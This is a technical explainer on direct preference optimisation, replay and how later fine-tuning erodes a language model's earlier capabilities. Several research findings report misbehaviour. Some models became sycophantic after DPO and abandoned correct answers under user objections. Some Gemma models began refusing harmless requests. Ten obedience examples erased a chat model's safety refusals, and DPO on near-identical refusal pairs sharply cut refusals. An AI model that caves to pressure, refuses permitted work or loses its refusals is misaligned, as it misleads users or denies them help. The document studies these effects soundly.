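# Direct preference optimisation and replay: keeping a language model's earlier capabilities through later fine-tuning

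## Training in stages and how earlier behaviour is lost

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Developers usually apply it late, to a model that can already write, follow instructions and solve problems. Like any later training, it can weaken those abilities. Replay guards against this by mixing earlier material, or material like it, into the new training. An evaluation gate is a set of tests and thresholds, fixed in advance, that the new version must pass before the team accepts it.

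A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from what the developers want. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights.

### The usual sequence of stages

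Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, most of a model's knowledge and general language ability comes from this stage.

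Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but uses a smaller, more carefully curated body of text with a lot of mathematics, code, reasoning and long documents. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and what follows that mixes specialised data with some of the general pre-training data. Including this general data is a form of replay, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists maintaining basic competence among the stage's aims.

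Everything after that is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate given answers token by token, so that a model that only continues text starts to answer questions in the expected form. Preference tuning, which includes DPO, trains the model towards responses that a human or automatic judge rates above the alternatives. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL depends on the earlier stages because, as the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it, RL "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes".

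The stages differ greatly in size. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for an open model with 16 billion weights. The learning rate in the last column sets the size of each adjustment to the weights.

| Stage | Material | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Web text, mathematics, code, science | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
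| Mid-training | Curated mathematics, code and reasoning | about 100 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | Long documents, then mathematics and code | about 194 billion, then 20 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | Worked answers | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| RL | Prompts with checkable instructions | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

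The first DPO run left Instella-MoE less accurate than its SFT checkpoint, even though the DPO learning rate is 5,000 times smaller than the one for pre-training. The model sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised sub-networks, and a mechanism for spreading the load among them kept changing the assignments. The top-ranked sub-network changed for 54% of tokens on average with that mechanism on, compared with 5% with it off. With it off, DPO improved response quality while preserving reasoning.

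Training time is split as unevenly as training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the family's 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days for pre-training, mid-training and long-context extension, and about nine for SFT, DPO and RL together. Most of what a late stage can damage would therefore take a long time to rebuild.

This order is conventional, but some teams depart from it. For the largest K2-Horizon model, developers trained five separate RL specialists, averaged their weights into one model, and then ran SFT to fill the gaps. *What Broke & Why* notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference tuning altogether. *Thomson* (2026) reports dropping the separate SFT stage after finding that it quickly degraded general ability, even with replay data in the mixture.

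### Four terms

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the prompt *x* and the tokens before it:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the answer has probability 0.1, their product, and log-probability −2.30. A log-probability nearer zero means a more likely answer. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out, pre-training raises the log-probability of whole documents, and SFT raises the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. DPO works on the difference between two such log-probabilities.

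KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If an old model assigns 90% to "Paris" and 10% to "Lyon" as the next word, and the new one assigns 50% to each, the KL divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Developers often add a KL penalty to the loss to keep a model's predictions close to those of the model it started from.

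On-policy data consists of responses generated by the model being trained. A model's own attempts at a set of algebra problems are on-policy for that model, while a textbook's solutions to the same problems are off-policy. The distinction matters for forgetting because off-policy answers can contradict the model's confident predictions. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the damage from SFT to tokens where the model gives one continuation high probability but the training data contains a different one.

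LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers. For that matrix, a LoRA of rank 16 trains two thin matrices containing 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

### What counts as forgetting

Forgetting here means a harmful change in capability or behaviour, relative to an earlier checkpoint, caused by later training. For example, after long-context extension, Instella-MoE handled long inputs well, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had dropped from 77.1 to 62.8, and its score on the coding test HumanEval+ from 59.9 to 55.0. This happened even though the training mixture contained material meant to prevent it. Liu and colleagues then trained the model on about 20 billion more tokens rich in mathematics and code. GSM8K rose to 81.5 and HumanEval+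 to 65.7, while the average on RULER, a long-context test, fell from 83.9 to 79.4.

Those scores don't show whether the model lost its mathematical skill in between and learned it again, or kept the skill but stopped using it. Three situations can produce similar benchmark scores, and they need different fixes.

Later training can remove a skill from a model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, caused this deliberately in a tiny model with 6 million weights, which they first trained on 100 billion tokens of text. A model can store only so much (they cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight), and this one was close to that limit. When they then trained it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English.

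A model can also retain a skill but stop showing it by default. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then moved on to 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 training steps. To check whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Even at the end of the new training, it got about 96% right, which it could not have done if the facts had been erased. In another test, training a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples designed to make it fully obedient cut its safety score from 100% to 0%, and training it on ten refusals brought the score back to about 99%. Until a model is retrained in this way, its users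 are no better off than if the skill had been erased.

Later training can also shift a model's defaults. The model can still do everything it could before, but it refuses more often, writes shorter answers or drops its formatting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite for this problem that separately measures what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it tends to do unasked, and how reliably it follows instructions and formats. In one example, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model trained further on legal data gained slightly on standard tests of knowledge and instruction following, but its verbosity fell by 4.3% and its multilingual robustness by 16.4%. Some of the Gemma models tested began to refuse vaguely worded but harmless requests. Whether such a shift counts as forgetting depends on the application, since some teams may want shorter answers.

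### Why new training disturbs old behaviour

A language model has no separate compartment for each skill. The same weights serve arithmetic, French and good manners, and a training step moves them in whatever direction reduces the loss on the current data. With weights θ, learning rate η and new data B, one step is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

and its effect on the loss for an old task A is, to a first approximation,

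$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the old task improves along with the new one. When they oppose each other, the old loss rises, and the step doesn't correct this because its formula contains nothing about A. Zheng and colleagues found opposed gradients in the first 150 steps of their experiment, when accuracy also collapsed.

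*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same update rule but overstates its effect, concluding that the old knowledge is destroyed and can't be recovered without retraining. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on two groups of invented people whose attributes came from separate lists, one for each group, then on new people whose attributes came only from the second list. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered even though none of those people reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

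Their explanation is that questions about hometowns resemble one another, so the model represents them in overlapping ways, and an update for one new person shifts the representation of everyone. This shared shift favours the new answers over the old ones but barely changes how the old ones are arranged relative to each other. Later, as the model learns the new people individually, the shared shift starts to interfere. The network rescales each internal representation to a fixed size, so a large shared component leaves less room for the details that distinguish people, and training removes it. Changes specific to single facts accumulate throughout and cause the slow, lasting loss.

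The account was partly supported in a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. Recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. Even in that case, removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random direction had no effect. These results cover only factual recall in one small model and may not apply to reasoning or refusals.

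*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) documents losses within one RL stage, even with a fixed set of prompts. As the model changes, different prompts yield a learning signal, so the training it effectively receives drifts away from skills it had already acquired.

### Learning the new and keeping the old

A model that changes easily learns quickly but also forgets quickly. Researchers call this conflict the stability-plasticity trade-off. Thede and colleagues observed it with two popular methods of limiting how much a model changes. Using a smaller LoRA and averaging the new weights with the old ones both reduced forgetting, but each also reduced the gain in legal skill that the training was meant to produce.

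Marek and colleagues argue that the conflict depends on whether the model has spare capacity and whether the loss includes anything that represents the old behaviour, so it is not inherent. They trained a model with 205 million weights further on mathematics, adding a KL penalty to keep its predictions on general text steady. It learned the mathematics and forgot very little. LoRA without replay learned less and forgot more than ordinary fine-tuning, but all methods used the same low learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one.

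The two results are compatible. Thede and colleagues tested restraints that limit all change, useful or harmful, whereas a replay term specifically penalises change on old material. But the Marek experiments used small models, with at most 1 billion weights, and Thede and colleagues found no consistent benefit from replacing legal data with general training data. General data may poorly represent what a particular model used to do.

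### Earlier history

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one, and then on problems involving two. After a single pass through the new problems, the network could no longer answer the old ones properly. They called this catastrophic interference. It cast doubt on the idea that such networks might model human memory, since children do not forget how to add one when they learn to add two.

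An early remedy for forgetting was rehearsal, which means training a network on some old items alongside the new ones. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a version for cases where the old items are no longer available. His method feeds the network random inputs, records its outputs, and uses those pairs in place of the old items. Using a language model to generate its own replay data applies the same idea.

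The best-known early case in language models is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built at OpenAI from GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a separate reward model on human rankings of outputs, and then used RL to raise the reward. People preferred the results by a wide margin, but scores fell below GPT-3's on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced it with replay in its simplest form, mixing the RL updates with updates that raised the log-probability of pre-training text, and people liked the outputs just as much. Newer models and RL methods have long since overtaken the ones used in this work.

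### The practical problem

Fine-tuning today typically starts from somebody else's finished model. In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) set out to add Welsh, British cultural knowledge and better use of a computer terminal to Nemotron 3 Super, an open Nvidia model with 120 billion weights. He trained a LoRA on nine datasets. The unmodified model generated 22% of the examples, a share he chose after trials with a related 4-billion-weight model. Accuracy on a Welsh science test rose from 54% to 72%, though the test had only 50 questions, and accuracy on GSM8K stayed at about 94%.

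An unchanged GSM8K score is weak evidence that refusals, answer length and the seven languages the model already supported are also unchanged. Comparing a new checkpoint only with the one just before it may not be enough either, because small losses can add up over several stages. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, argues for measuring forgetting across the whole post-training sequence. A team that must add a stage to a good checkpoint has to decide what to train on, how much of that should be old material, and what results would justify replacing the old checkpoint with the new one.

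## How direct preference optimisation works

A training stage protects behaviour by design only if its loss or data represents that behaviour. DPO's loss is a short formula that uses four log-probabilities per preference pair, so we can work out exactly what it protects. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a simpler alternative to RL from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT. In theory, DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or RL.

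### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts with a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*). The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

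Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

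The second ingredient is the objective that RL from human feedback pursues. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, a frozen copy of the checkpoint at the start of the stage. The aim is a high average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

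The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of responses the reward model was trained on, which are the only ones the reward model scores accurately. It also helps prevent the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on post-training, works through the algebra line by line. Writing out the KL divergence and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

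$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, the partition function *Z*(*x*), fixes that. The expression then equals a true KL divergence minus log *Z*(*x*), which π cannot affect. Since a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, the best policy is

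$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimum is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The optimum gives the better response a probability of 73% when β = 1 and above 99.99% when β = 0.1.

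Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it sums over every possible response. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for both halves of a preference pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two rewards, and the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a human choice that contains nothing but the two models. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss, with *y_c* for the chosen response and *y_r* for the rejected one:

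$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside the sigmoid is the reward margin, which is β times how much the chosen response's log-probability has risen relative to the rejected response's since the start of the stage. The loss takes about four lines of code.

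DPO is mathematically equivalent to RL from human feedback only under ideal conditions. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) notes that the equivalence requires the implied reward to be right for every prompt and response, which no model fitted to a finite set of pairs achieves. The talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* adds that a real network has a limited set of weights and so cannot represent every policy. It gives examples in which DPO leaves a model with a lower true reward than it had at the start. The outcome depends on how the preference pairs are distributed, and there is no general way to predict it.

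### What one training step does

Write *m* for the reward margin, and *g_c* and *g_r* for the gradients of the log-probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and the rejected response. The gradient of the loss is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m)\,(g_c - g_r)\big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−*m*) scales this push. It is 0.5 for a pair with a margin of zero, 0.95 for a pair that the model has wrongly moved to a margin of −3, and 0.05 for a pair at +3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the implied reward puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

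"Wrong order" here refers to the change since the reference, which is what the margin measures, and not to the model's actual ranking. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −46 and −42. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.6 and the weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, yet the model still finds the rejected response about 55 times as likely. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction. The problem is mild in this example because the weight falls slowly at a low β. At a higher β, it would approach zero much sooner.

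Now take a pair that the reference already ranks correctly, with the chosen response at −40 and the rejected one at −50. At the start, the model in training is identical to the reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Some steps later the chosen response is at −42 and the rejected one at −58. With β = 0.1,

$$m = 0.1 \times \big[(-42 + 40) - (-58 + 50)\big] = 0.1 \times (-2 + 8) = 0.6$$

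and the loss has fallen to −log σ(0.6), about 0.44. By the measure that training optimises, this is progress. But the chosen response has lost 2 units of log-probability, which makes it only about 0.14 times as likely as before. The margin grew because the rejected response fell further.

Other changes would have given exactly the same loss:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | Loss | Chosen response's probability multiplied by |
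|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to −34 | stays at −50 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 403 |
| −40 to −37 | −50 to −53 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 20 |
| −40 to −42 | −50 to −58 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The loss is the same for each of these rows because the subtraction that removed the partition function also removed any dependence on the absolute probabilities of the two responses.

### Likelihood displacement

The last row of the table shows likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls while the reward margin rises. This is common in practice, and Lambert shows it in a DPO run on a model with 1 billion weights, where the margin widens steadily while the chosen log-probability drifts down. Since probabilities sum to 1, the probability lost by the chosen response must move to other responses, and whether this does any harm depends on which responses gain it.

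Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied the problem in its simplest form, using single-token responses to one prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. They trained three models with DPO to prefer one token over another. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

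The proposed explanation depends on how a model represents tokens. The model stores a vector for each token, and tokens with related meanings have related vectors. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between the two words' vectors. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what makes both words negative, and the remaining direction can happen to favour "Yes".

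The same thing happened on a realistic task, where it weakened a behaviour the models already had. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that refused most unsafe requests and used DPO to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. The share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to a very similar one, and probability moved to answers that complied.

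To find the responsible pairs, they derived a score from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes from the text so far before predicting each token. With *H_c* and *H_r* for the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected response, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r \rangle - \lVert H_c \rVert^2$$

A higher score means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and the ranking by score matched the severity of displacement exactly. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more likely. The number of characters or words that differ between the responses, a more obvious measure, barely predicted displacement. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse.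 Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusals fell again beyond that, so the remedy discards most of the data.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, measured how DPO affects responses that are not in the preference pair. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 preference pairs and tracked the log-probabilities of other responses to the same prompts, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and random text. Almost all of these fell during DPO, as did the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The exception was the sequence of tokens to which the model already assigned the highest probability. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The chosen response's log-probability fell more when the model had undergone longer SFT before DPO.

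They call this the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities, taken to lower the third token's probability, changes them to about 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The first token gains probability, while the second loses about half of its own even though the step did not target it. If the step had lowered the first token's probability instead, the second's would have risen to 10.7%. Lowering the probability of an already unlikely token concentrates probability on the most likely one, and this is typical when the rejected responses come from people or other models.

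The two accounts disagree about whether squeezing explains displacement. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response's probability cannot fall in the simplified setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed the effect, with single-token answers and a fixed representation of the prompt, because the upward push on it outweighs the squeeze. In the example above, pushing the second token up and the third down raises the second from 9% to 21%. The chosen response's probability can fall only if the internal representations change during training, as they do in a real network. Ren and Sutherland accept that the effect is more complicated in practice and regard the two sets of conclusions as compatible. Some later work, such as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, uses "squeezing" and "displacement" interchangeably despite this difference.

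The two accounts imply different choices of training data. If squeezing is the main danger, developers should use on-policy pairs, whose rejected responses the model already finds likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, similarly attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model can already tell apart from the preferred ones but that still produce too large a gradient. But the refusal pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment were on-policy, and the collapse still happened. On-policy data is therefore not enough if the two responses in a pair are nearly the same, and pairs from other models can be safe if the responses are clearly distinct.

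Ren and Sutherland also tested their own remedy, which is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO no longer pushes down the probability of responses that are already improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained the usual way. After four passes of DPO, its answers won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The method is an odd choice for a model whose earlier behaviour matters, because it deliberately teaches responses that DPO must then remove, and the comparisons measured only the quality of answers.

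How much displacement matters depends on the task. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement must often be harmless there. In mathematics, only a few responses are correct, so almost any probability they lose goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues connect this to earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

### What the reference model protects

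Including a frozen copy of the old model in the loss does not ensure that DPO preserves old behaviour in general, because the loss uses only two numbers from that copy for each training pair, its log-probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. These can be computed in advance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed them once, before the first update, and kept no reference model in memory during training. Lambert recommends the same method, which cuts peak memory by about half. One of the paper's experiments had 24,000 training pairs, so the loss used 48,000 numbers from the old model. Those numbers contain no information about how the old model translated French or wrote code, unless the pairs include such prompts.

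The objective from which DPO is derived has a stronger penalty, because its KL term averages over responses that the model generates during training. If the model starts to respond strangely to a training prompt, those responses appear in the samples and the KL term penalises them. DPO generates no responses during training. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that DPO restrains the model only on the kinds of response in the dataset, and that the KL divergence from the reference can grow without limit if the reference gives too little probability to other parts of the response space. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly shows that, even with infinitely many pairs, many different policies minimise the loss equally well if the data doesn't cover some responses.

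Both results concern other responses to the training prompts. Unrelated prompts do not appear in the DPO formula at all, nor in the KL penalty of RL, which also covers only the training prompts. The model's behaviour on unrelated prompts changes because it uses the same weights for all prompts, and no term in the loss opposes the change. The damage is limited indirectly, because training starts from the reference model, the learning rate is tiny, the run is short, and the gradient shrinks as the margins between preferred and rejected responses grow.

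Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) documented an unintended change of this kind in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, a fully open model, 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly. They then objected to each answer in 11 ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and the RL stage that followed did not reverse the increase.

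The preference data did not explicitly teach the model to give in wrongly to users' objections. Only 4% of the pairs involved conversations with more than one turn. A search of about 260,000 examples found 11 in which a user made a factual correction, and the chosen response did not wrongly give in in any of them. The behaviour came from a difference between the models that wrote the responses. For much of the data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and the larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. After training on these pairs alone, the model gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%.

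The result also shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses caused most of the increase. SFT on the same chosen responses produced less than half of it. Six other preference losses produced at least as large an increase as DPO, including ORPO and SimPO, which use no reference model, and IPO, which uses one. If the reference model protected behaviour outside the training pairs, the losses without one should have changed that behaviour clearly more than DPO did, but DPO and IPO also produced large shifts. Filtering out as many as 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect, because the signal was spread thinly across the dataset.

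### Whether a high β preserves previous behaviour

Documentation for fine-tuning services often describes β as a setting that balances the old model against the new preferences. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) gives a range from 0 to 2 and describes values near 2 as strongly favouring previous behaviour. Its explanation is that a larger β makes the sigmoid saturate at smaller differences in log-probability, so the weights change less.

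On the pairs in the training data, a larger β generally keeps the model closer to the reference model. If people would prefer the chosen response 90% of the time, the margin that fits their choices is 2.2. To reach that margin, the chosen response must gain 22 units of log-probability on the rejected one when β = 0.1, but only 1.1 when β = 2. However, most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In that case, β affects how quickly the gradient shrinks but doesn't set a margin at which it reaches zero.

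Early in training, a larger β has the opposite effect. Ren and Sutherland show that the strength of the push is β times the weighting factor, so a larger β pushes harder until the margin has grown. At the start, the push is 0.05 for β = 0.1 and 1.0 for β = 2. The push for β = 2 becomes weaker than the push for β = 0.1 only once the chosen response has gained almost 2 units on the rejected one. After a gain of 6 units, the push is 0.035 for β = 0.1 and about 0.00001 for β = 2. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients and removes much of the initial difference, but a high β does not make training gentle from the first step.

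A more serious problem is that β multiplies the difference between the two responses' changes in log-probability, so if both fall by the same amount, the loss stays the same whatever β is. For example, if β is 2, the conservative end of OpenAI's range, and the chosen response's log-probability falls from −40 to −60 while the rejected one's falls from −50 to −71, the margin is 2 and the loss is a low 0.13, but the chosen response is now about two billionths as likely as it was. Nothing in the loss prevents this, though few real runs would go that far.

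A high β limits how far the training pairs separate, but it has no direct effect on prompts outside the pairs. It can help preserve behaviour on those prompts indirectly, because the weights almost stop changing once the margins saturate, and a lower learning rate or a shorter run has a similar effect. There is little evidence that β does more than this. Rafailov and colleagues varied β from 0.05 to 5 and plotted reward against KL divergence, but they measured both on film-review prompts like those in training. A team that wants to know whether other skills survived has to test them.

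Values of β from different recipes are also hard to compare, since some versions of the loss divide by the length of the response. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses such a version and lists β = 5 for seven of the eight open models it trains, far above OpenAI's maximum. For responses of 500 tokens, this has about the same effect as β = 0.01 in the original loss, which sums log-probabilities over all tokens. Only the modified version is length-normalised, although the paper describes this as inherent to DPO.

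### Changes to the loss

Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO, and a few of them bear on retention. The simplest adds an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)\big]$$

The setting λ fixes its strength. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in *Smaug* (2024), puts a penalty inside the sigmoid that applies only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability:

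$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(m - \beta\lambda \max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)\right)\right]$$

Length normalisation divides each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens, |*y*|:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

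Without it, a long response can dominate the margin simply because small changes add up over many tokens. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the sigmoid and gives the pair a fixed target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

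Once the chosen response has gained 1/(2τ) on the rejected one, further separation increases the loss, so training cannot widen the gap for ever.

The table applies each loss to the earlier example to show which ones address displacement. It compares the displaced outcome (−42 and −58) with the better one, in which the chosen response becomes more likely (−37 and −53). Both responses have 40 tokens.

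| Loss | Start | Chosen response falls | Chosen response rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| With SFT term, λ = 0.1 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 4.14 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Length-normalised, β = 5 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

Length normalisation and IPO are useful for other reasons, but in this example they penalise the fall no more than DPO does. Razin and colleagues repeated their experiments with IPO and found displacement there too. With the SFT term, the healthier outcome has a clearly lower loss, though at this strength the displaced outcome still has a slightly lower loss than the starting model. That would no longer be true once λ reached about 0.13. With DPO-Positive, the displaced outcome has a higher loss than the starting model.

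In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs by CHES score raised refusals more. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term on Llama 3 8B, and both did worse than the paper's own method, which keeps the difficult pairs and takes the order of training into account. That comparison measured how well the models matched preferences, so it gives little evidence about older skills.

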